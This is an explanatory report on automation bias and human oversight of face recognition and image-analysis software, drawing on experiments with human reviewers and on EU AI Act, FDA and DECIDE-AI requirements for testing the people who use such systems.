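The average person is wrong 10% to 30% of the time when comparing two photos of strangers, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested 36 students on candidate lists from software that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Each student judged 300 lists of eight faces, which the software had selected from more than a million passport photos. Half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant.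 The students were right on 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children. The task was hard partly because the faces looked alike and partly because the two photos of each adult were almost ten years apart on average.

A newer experiment tested lookalikes with recent, good-quality photos. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each. Three pairs showed the same person. The other nine showed different people to whom one of four commercial algorithms had given a high similarity score. The researchers grouped these nine by how rarely the algorithm scores two strangers so highly:

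| How often two strangers get such a score | Volunteers who accepted them as the same person |
|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 comparisons | 8.5% |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |

For the rarest lookalikes, the published measures imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the pairs from two of the algorithms and about 29% of those from another, although all four algorithms had similar accuracy on their own. An agency that compares products only by their error rates could therefore choose one whose mistakes its staff are more likely to miss.

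A stricter threshold leaves far fewer false matches, although reviewers catch a smaller share of them, as Edakoth and colleagues warn. In a million comparisons of strangers, a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 lets through 1,000 pairs, of which volunteers like these would accept about 90. At one in 100,000, the software lets through ten pairs, and they would accept about two. The algorithms missed at most 1% of true matches at any of these settings, so with good photos the strict threshold is clearly better, but the agency shouldn't count on its staff to catch the few false matches that remain.

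Human reviewers can also fail to confirm true matches. The volunteers rejected a third of them or said they weren't sure. The test used the true matches with the lowest scores, so the share would be smaller in everyday work. But at a border where nearly every traveller is genuine, even a much smaller share could mean that reviewers wrongly stop many more travellers than they detect impostors.

### How the software's answer changes the user's

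Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided. Howard and colleagues' 2020 experiment tested what happens when people see a decision. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw a label saying "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite, so the labels contained no useful information.

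| Label | Accepted two different people as the same | Recognised two photos of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before they said "same person", but hardly changed their ability to tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. That ability should have declined if labels draw attention away from the faces, as an earlier study had suggested. Telling users to look more carefully is therefore unlikely to remove the effect.

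Labels from a computer and from a person had almost the same influence, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). As in Gaube and colleagues' experiment with clinicians, people may anchor on any answer they see.

The labels changed the rate of false matches by only eight percentage points. Much larger effects are possible when the faces are hard and the software is usually wrong. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, recruited 320 people online and divided them into 16 groups of 20. Each person judged 30 pairs of faces, which were either moderately difficult ("normal") or hard. Most groups answered first, then saw the system's suggestion and similarity score, and could revise. The researchers started with a real face recognition system that was about 95%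 accurate and reversed some of its scores to create worse ones. The table shows participants' accuracy before and after they saw the suggestions:

| Accuracy of the system | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

Participants with hard pairs didn't notice when a system was wrong 95% of the time. If they had, it would have been very useful, because they could have done the opposite of what it suggested. In a survey afterwards, they rated the accurate and inaccurate systems as about equally useful, while participants with normal pairs could tell them apart. On balance, participants lost about 30% of their correct answers on hard pairs when using the worst system, while the best one corrected only about 17% of their wrong answers.

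The choice of pairs may explain part of this difference. In each set, 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person, and the researchers chose hard pairs that had left earlier participants unsure. When the worst system wrongly labelled such a pair as different people, its answer fitted a doubt the participant already had. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether people would reject a true match. Only six pairs in each set tested whether they would accept a false match, which is the mistake that can get an innocent person arrested.

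Some groups used a system that deteriorated from 95% to 5% accuracy during the session. On normal pairs, participants' accuracy fell from 71% to 67% when nobody told them about the change, and from 70% to 69% when they received a notice. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that a simple notice can prevent automation bias. But a three-point difference between the two drops is weak evidence, because the groups had 20 people each and individual accuracy varied widely.

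### Showing users the system's record before they start

If users can't tell a good system from a bad one while they work, an agency could show them beforehand. Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, her doctoral thesis, tested such an introduction with 240 new participants. They judged ten pairs alone and then saw a table comparing their answers with the system's. Half of them also saw the true answers. They then judged 30 more pairs with the system's help. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw each suggestion:

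| Introduction | Hard pairs, 95% system | Hard pairs, 5% system | Normal pairs, 95% system | Normal pairs, 5% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7 | −14 | +10 | −3 |
| System's answers only | +7 | −12 | +4 | −13 |
| System's answers and true answers | +14 | −4 | +4 | −2 |

When the introduction included the true answers, it doubled the benefit of the good system on hard pairs and removed most of the harm from the bad one. When it omitted them, it made little difference on hard pairs, and on normal pairs the bad system reduced participants' accuracy more than it did for people who had no introduction. A user who disagrees with the system and is not told who is right may conclude that she made the mistake.

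The groups without an introduction came from the earlier experiments (the thesis reports a loss of 14 points, the published paper 16). Differences between the two sets of participants could therefore explain some of the results. The smaller gain from the good system on normal pairs may also mean little, because participants who had an introduction started out more accurate and had less room to improve.

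Ten pairs can expose a terrible system but are too few to judge a good one. A system with 85% accuracy would get all ten right about one time in five, and users who saw that would probably trust it too much. When an agency introduces the system, it should therefore show users known errors, especially lookalikes that the software wrongly matched, and tell them how common such errors are in practice.

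### Combining two independent judgements

An agency can also hide the software's answer from the user and combine it with the user's judgement afterwards. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) took 73 people's ratings of 84 pairs of photos and averaged each person's rating with the similarity score from a face recognition model. The 73 people included 27 forensic face examiners.

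The average of a person's and the model's ratings was more accurate than either alone if the two were similarly accurate. The model's area under the curve was 0.947, and a person could improve the result if theirs was no more than about 0.092 lower, or roughly 0.855. People much further below the model usually made the result worse. The researchers chose this cut-off using the same answers they used to measure the benefit, so an agency should test its own staff on separate pairs before deciding whose ratings to include.

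Users who make the final decision tend to waste this potential. In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, people using a simulated face recognition system became more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even when the researchers placed those errors only on face pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly.

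### From a match to an arrest

Edakoth and colleagues cite news reports of people harmed by such errors. CBS News reported in 2020 on a wrongful arrest in Detroit, and ABC7 New York reported in 2025 on a man wrongly jailed by New York police. The BBC reported the same year on a man whom the London Metropolitan Police's face recognition system had mistaken for a wanted person. A wrongful arrest shows that an error got past every human check, but preventing the next one requires finding out which check failed.

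Suppose a camera films a thief and the police search a database that has a 50% chance of including him. If he is in it, the software ranks him first 90% of the time. Before anyone looks at the score or other evidence, the chance that the first candidate is the thief is only 45%. If the thief isn't in the database, the first candidate is an innocent person who looks like him.

Detectives might next show the candidate's photo to a witness in a line-up. Suppose a witness picks the thief 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick would then raise the chance that the candidate is guilty from 45% to 83%. But the software selected the candidate because he resembles the thief, so a witness might pick him 40% of the time even if he is innocent. A pick would then raise the chance of guilt only to 55%. Detectives who treat the line-up as independent evidence count the resemblance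 twice, much as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study double-counted evidence they shared with the model.

An independent check has to use something other than the face. Detectives can find out where the suspect's phone was during the theft, whether he was at work, or whether his height and tattoos match the thief's. A general description such as "a man in his thirties" adds little, because a lookalike will usually fit it too.

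Detectives may skip these checks because they trust the software too much or because they investigate poorly whatever the source of the lead. If they have evidence that the suspect was at work but dismiss it because of the match, they make a commission error, which better training on the software's limits might prevent. If they would have arrested him just as quickly after an anonymous phone call, the software gave them the wrong name but did not cause the poor investigation. A rule requiring independent evidence before any arrest would help in both cases, while a warning about algorithms would help only in the first.

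Howard and colleagues found that labels from people and computers had the same influence, which is a reason not to assume that automation is to blame. Researchers could test this by giving detectives the same case file, telling some that the suspect's name came from a face search and others that it came from a caller, and comparing which checks they request. For real cases, a police force would need to save the full list of candidates with their scores, the judgement the reviewer made before learning anything else about the suspects, and the time of each later step.

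### Computer vision for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear safeguards are inspections that check whether countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors and analysts search satellite images, surveillance footage and public photos, and software can mark objects that might interest them. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States studied how such marks affect a person's search.

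In one task, participants looked for a grey letter T among similar shapes on a cloudy grey background. In another, they looked for the curved cooling towers of power stations in photos that might also show smokestacks, windmills or plumes of steam. The researchers simulated the software, so they could choose how often it was right. The software could draw a box around a real target, draw one around a wrong object, leave a target unmarked, or mark a wrong object while missing a target elsewhere in the same image. Most participants were online workers.

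Without support, participants answered 79% of the letter images correctly. They did better with simulated software, even when it was right on only half of the images, and more accurate software helped them more. But with more accurate software, they also responded faster and were less likely to notice its errors. When the researchers repeated the experiment with software that made only one kind of error, people again caught a smaller share of the errors when the software was more accurate.

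Targets that the software missed caused the most trouble, because people can find them only by searching the whole image. In a separate test without support, participants found 72% of the targets. With support, they often missed more than half of the targets that the software left unmarked. The Nottingham mammography study had similar results.

Gastelum and colleagues also compared online workers with a few nuclear experts on the cooling towers, using software that was right 80% of the time. Correct outputs helped both groups, but wrong outputs made the online workers less accurate than they were without support. Wrong outputs did not seem to harm the experts, though with so few of them, the researchers could easily have missed some harm. They add that an inspector who has to judge unfamiliar equipment may respond more like a novice.

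They recommend a lower threshold, which produces more false marks but fewer missed targets. They expect colleagues to help dismiss the false marks, whereas nobody may look again at an image without marks. A lower threshold makes sense if an inspector can check each mark quickly. But if real targets are much rarer than in the experiment, inspectors may start to ignore the marks.

### Which clinical findings apply

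The advice to lower the threshold does not suit face searches. In mammography and in the Sandia tasks, a person can often dismiss a false mark more easily than find a missed target. With faces, the opposite may be true. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, point out that software often misses a true match for a reason that people can see, such as a mask or a poor photo. If a strict system makes a false match, the two people probably look alike to a human too. A lower threshold adds more strangers to the candidate list, and the user might mistake any of them for the right person.

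Clinics can also send uncertain cases to a person and let the model handle the rest. In her thesis, Estévez Almenzar simulated this with 543 pairs of faces and two models that together were 93.5% accurate. When people reviewed the 10% of pairs on which the models were least certain or disagreed, accuracy rose by about three percentage points. But both models may give a close lookalike a high score, and then no person would review the pair. So a police force that uses this method should still have a person review every match that could lead to an arrest.

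Answering before seeing the output is a weaker safeguard in face matching than it was for the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study, who rarely revised their answers. The participants in Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' study also answered first, but the worst system still misled them on hard pairs. They had no specialist training and were right only slightly more than half the time on their own, so they had little reason to stick to their first answers.

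Time pressure seems to affect people matching faces as it affected the pathologists who estimated tumour cells under a countdown. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people relied more on the system when they had to hurry. Face matching also shares the problem of rare targets, since few travellers are impostors. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that the software helps people with these rare mismatches but can also bias them.

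In a second experiment, White and colleagues gave their candidate lists to 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists at work and had an average of eight years in the job. The officers did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces in suspected fraud cases, scored about 20 percentage points higher. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the examiners may have been more talented from the start. But the ordinary officers' results suggest that years of practice do little to improve accuracy if nobody tells reviewers when they are wrong.

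An agency can provide this feedback with test cases. It can pair two photos of the same volunteer taken years apart, or search for a volunteer who isn't in the database and use the closest lookalike. By inserting these pairs into everyday work, it can measure how often its staff accept a false match and then show them the right answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 10% to 20%, it would need at least about 200 lookalike pairs in each period, or ten for each of 20 reviewers. Someone would also have to make sure that no test case leads to an arrest.

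## What regulators and reporting standards ask about the user

The law rarely requires an agency or clinic to test its staff with known errors. European law requires developers of high-risk AI to help users stay aware of automation bias, and American rules require makers of detection software to show that it improves readers' performance. Neither sets a limit on how often users may follow a wrong output. DECIDE-AI, a voluntary guideline for researchers, contains the most detailed questions about users.

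### What Article 14 requires of the developer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Most software that interprets medical images is in this class, because European device law already requires an independent body to assess it. Software that searches for a face among many is also listed as high-risk, but software that checks a traveller against one passport photo is not. Factory software that looks only for quality defects is usually not high-risk, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes quality control unrelated to safety from its definition of a safety function.

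Article 14 covers human oversight and applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

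A provider could try to meet this last requirement with a warning in the manual, although warnings and training worked poorly in the experiments described earlier. Article 14 doesn't require the provider to show that users resist wrong outputs, but it does require effective oversight overall, so a regulator could find a warning insufficient. The technical standards that should settle such questions are still being prepared.

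Article 14 also names only automation bias, which is one of the two ways to misuse a model. A provider that addressed only bias would miss automation neglect, which did more harm in the lung pathology trial. The duty to help users interpret the output correctly could cover neglect implicitly.

### What the law requires of the clinic or police force

Under the Act, an organisation that uses the system is its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and report the problem.

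The provider can build a safeguard into the software, such as hiding the marks until the radiologist has saved an answer, or identify one for the clinic to carry out. The clinic has to work out what "support" means for its own staff, because a provider that sells to hundreds of hospitals can't know how many images each radiologist reads in an hour. The Act sets no minimum reading time and doesn't require staff to pass a test.

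The general duty to train staff became weaker in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A separate requirement still applies that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 21% of the rarest lookalikes as the same person. If two reviewers each made mistakes at that rate, independently of each other, both would accept only about 4% of the pairs. But if one pair in five were so similar that 80% of people accepted it, and about 6% accepted each of the others, the average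 would still be 21% and both reviewers would accept about 13%. The second reviewer would still catch more than a third of the errors that got past the first.

The rule has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the uses in which a false match can do the most harm. National or EU lawmakers can waive the second check for these uses if they consider it disproportionate.

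Article 26 also forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search of recorded images. Detectives might meet this requirement by also having a witness identify the suspect in a line-up, but that adds little evidence when the software has already picked out a lookalike.

### When the European rules apply

As of early December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and the European Union adopted it in July 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

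| System | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as remote face identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A model already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The same applies to new copies of the model, so a clinic that buys mammography software in 2029 could receive a product that never had to comply with Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

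The rules for medical software could change again before they apply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may limit requirements such as Article 14 for those products. It cannot limit the deployer's duties in Article 26 in this way.

A separate reform of medical device law, which the European Commission (2025) proposed in December 2025, could go further. It includes a change to the AI Act's list of product laws. The list has two parts, and the July amendments moved machinery to the part where Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly. If medical devices followed, any equivalent duties would have to be in device law. The *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports that during the 2026 negotiations the Parliament had already favoured putting the AI requirements into product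 law, while the member states insisted on keeping both sets of rules.

The Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing, so they benefit from keeping the requirements, just as manufacturers would benefit from removing them.

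### How the American regulator treats image software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, but only if it meets four conditions. One condition is that the software is not intended to analyse medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). A model that marks tumours on mammograms is therefore a device, even if a radiologist makes every decision.

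According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), exempt software must also let health professionals review the basis of each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The current version of the guidance, dated 6 January 2026, replaced a 2022 version that critics considered too restrictive. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued it without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

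According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the current guidance warns that clinicians may rely too much on a recommendation, particularly when time is short. Software for time-critical decisions therefore remains a device. The guidance presents independent review as the remedy for automation bias. Such review could work for a drug recommendation that lists the patient's allergies and kidney function, which a doctor can check in a few seconds. It is less promising for images, given the weaknesses of heat maps.

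This discussion of automation bias helps to decide which software is regulated, but it doesn't specify what the maker of a mammography model should test. The maker has to find that in the FDA's rules for particular kinds of device.

### When the FDA expects tests with users

The FDA's rule for medical image analysers, which covers software that marks suspicious places on X-rays and mammograms, requires evidence that the device improves readers' performance. This evidence can come from a reader study, tests of the software alone or side-by-side comparisons, "as applicable". The company must also describe the intended users, how they should read the images and what training they need.

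In guidance revised in 2022, the FDA recommends that reader studies of detection software compare reading with and without the device, using readers who resemble its intended users. It allows these studies to include a higher proportion of cases with disease than a clinic would see. A reader study is most likely to be needed when the software differs substantially from products already on the market, because testing such software alone shows little about how people will respond to it.

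An average improvement can hide a serious drop in performance on cancers the model doesn't mark, as in the earlier break-even example. To see that drop, a buyer would need separate results for the cases the model gets wrong.

For triage software that only changes the order of work, the company instead has to show that triage is effective, for example that doctors open urgent scans sooner. A doctor who is reassured by a scan's low position in the queue could still miss a clot.

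Human-factors testing checks whether people can use a device safely. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends it for devices that could cause serious harm if the user makes a mistake. Users carry out the most important tasks under realistic conditions while observers record errors and near misses. The guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each user group. If one in ten users would misread a score as a probability of cancer, a test with 15 users has a 79% chance of including at least one who would.

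Such a test is much worse at measuring automation bias. If each of the 15 radiologists read two cancers that the model had left unmarked, there would be only 30 readings. If they detected the cancer in 71% of those readings, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, so a fall of ten points could easily go unnoticed. A company needs human-factors testing to find confusing screens and a reader study to measure how the output changes decisions.

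On 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its general 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The withdrawal doesn't affect the rule for image analysers, because that rule is a binding regulation. But the FDA regulates devices rather than the practice of medicine, and it has no equivalent of Article 26 specifying whom a hospital must put in charge of oversight.

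### DECIDE-AI and the missing evidence about users

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published DECIDE-AI in 2022, after consulting 151 experts from 18 countries. It is a checklist for reporting the first small studies of AI decision support in live clinical use, which come after tests on stored data and before large trials. It has 17 items specific to AI, and many of them concern users:

- **Before the study:** who the intended users are, how the researchers recruited them and how they trained them.
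- **During use:** what the screen showed, when users saw it, and who made the final decision.
- **Results:** how often people used the system as intended, how often they agreed with it, why they overruled it, and whether it changed their minds.
- **Human factors:** which methods the researchers used to study usability, what they found, and how users' performance changed as they learned.

Reporting these items would reveal much of what Article 14 leaves vague. But DECIDE-AI covers only reporting and sets no standard that a system must meet, so a study can follow it fully and still describe a system that misleads its users. Agreement rates also mean little without the users' unaided answers, which researchers have to plan to collect. Randomised trials have a separate guideline, CONSORT-AI (2020), under which reports should state what expertise users needed and how the output contributed to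 decisions.

An earlier review had shown the need for such a checklist. *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey et al., 2021) examined 37 studies, published between 2010 and May 2019, that compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without machine learning decision support. The median study had four clinicians, and only four studies (11%) reported feedback from users. Of 107 results tested for statistical significance, 54 showed an improvement, four showed a decline, and 49 showed no change or an unclear one. The reviewers found no link between the software and better performance in the studies set in realistic clinical conditions.

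Two later reviews, Zhao and colleagues' review of cancer imaging and *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, show that small reader studies and tests of algorithms in isolation are still common. Neither repeats the 2021 count of studies with user feedback, so they can't show whether the share has risen from 11% since DECIDE-AI appeared.

### What a buyer still has to request

| Evidence about users | European AI Act, once it applies | FDA rule for image analysers | DECIDE-AI (voluntary) |
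|---|---|---|---|
| The software improves users' accuracy | Article 14 sets no such test | Required, though not always through a reader study | Asks for results from clinical use |
| Users resist wrong outputs | Provider must help them stay aware of automation bias | No separate pass mark | Asks about agreement and changes of mind |
| Users have suitable training | Deployer must ensure it for those who oversee the system | Company must describe it | Asks what training they received |
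| Users keep their unaided skills | No specific test | No specific test | Asks about learning during the study |

A buyer can fill these gaps by requiring in the contract that the vendor provide access to the model's logs and the full counts of unaided answers, model outputs and final answers from its reader study.

### Is a required human check a safeguard?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. He argues that these policies can make matters worse because they make a faulty system look acceptable and shift blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who uses it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the employee's position a "moral crumple zone", because the employee takes the blame for a failure they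 had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

A radiologist could easily be blamed for an error that other people's choices helped cause. The vendor and hospital choose the model, the threshold, the screen and the number of images she must read. If she spends 25 seconds on a mammogram and misses a tumour that the model didn't mark, the hospital can point out that the decision was hers. Article 26 of the EU AI Act offers her some protection, since it requires the hospital to provide the necessary support, but she might have to show that she made the error because her workload was heavier than the system allowed for.

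*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that better systems are harder to supervise, because accuracy encourages trust and people who trust a system notice fewer of its failures. The Sandia experiments with simulated software found the same pattern. But a better model also makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one model misses 150 of 1,000 cancers and radiologists find 39% of those, leaving about 92 undetected. A better model misses ten, and radiologists who trust it find only one, leaving nine. Patients are much safer with the better model, but the human check catches one missed cancer instead of about 58. A regulator would then be wrong to treat that check as the main safeguard.

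Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from poor conditions rather than from a fixed human limit. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where staff used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule some scores.

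Those workers had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, so they could recognise when the score didn't fit the other information. A radiologist often has only the image that the model has already analysed. Training can still help when the user and model share the same evidence, as the specialist face examiners' results suggest, but the experienced Nottingham readers missed most of the cancers that the software left unmarked. Competence and authority, two of the qualities that Article 26 requires, are not enough if the user has no independent evidence or no time to look for it.

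Both sides could accept a rule like the one Green proposes, which would require agencies to show evidence that people can perform the oversight before adopting an algorithm. For a breast clinic, this would mean measuring how many of the model's errors its readers correct at their normal pace, and how many of the model's accurate marks they reject. If the readers corrected few of the errors, the clinic would have to change the arrangement or justify using the model without relying on them to catch its errors.
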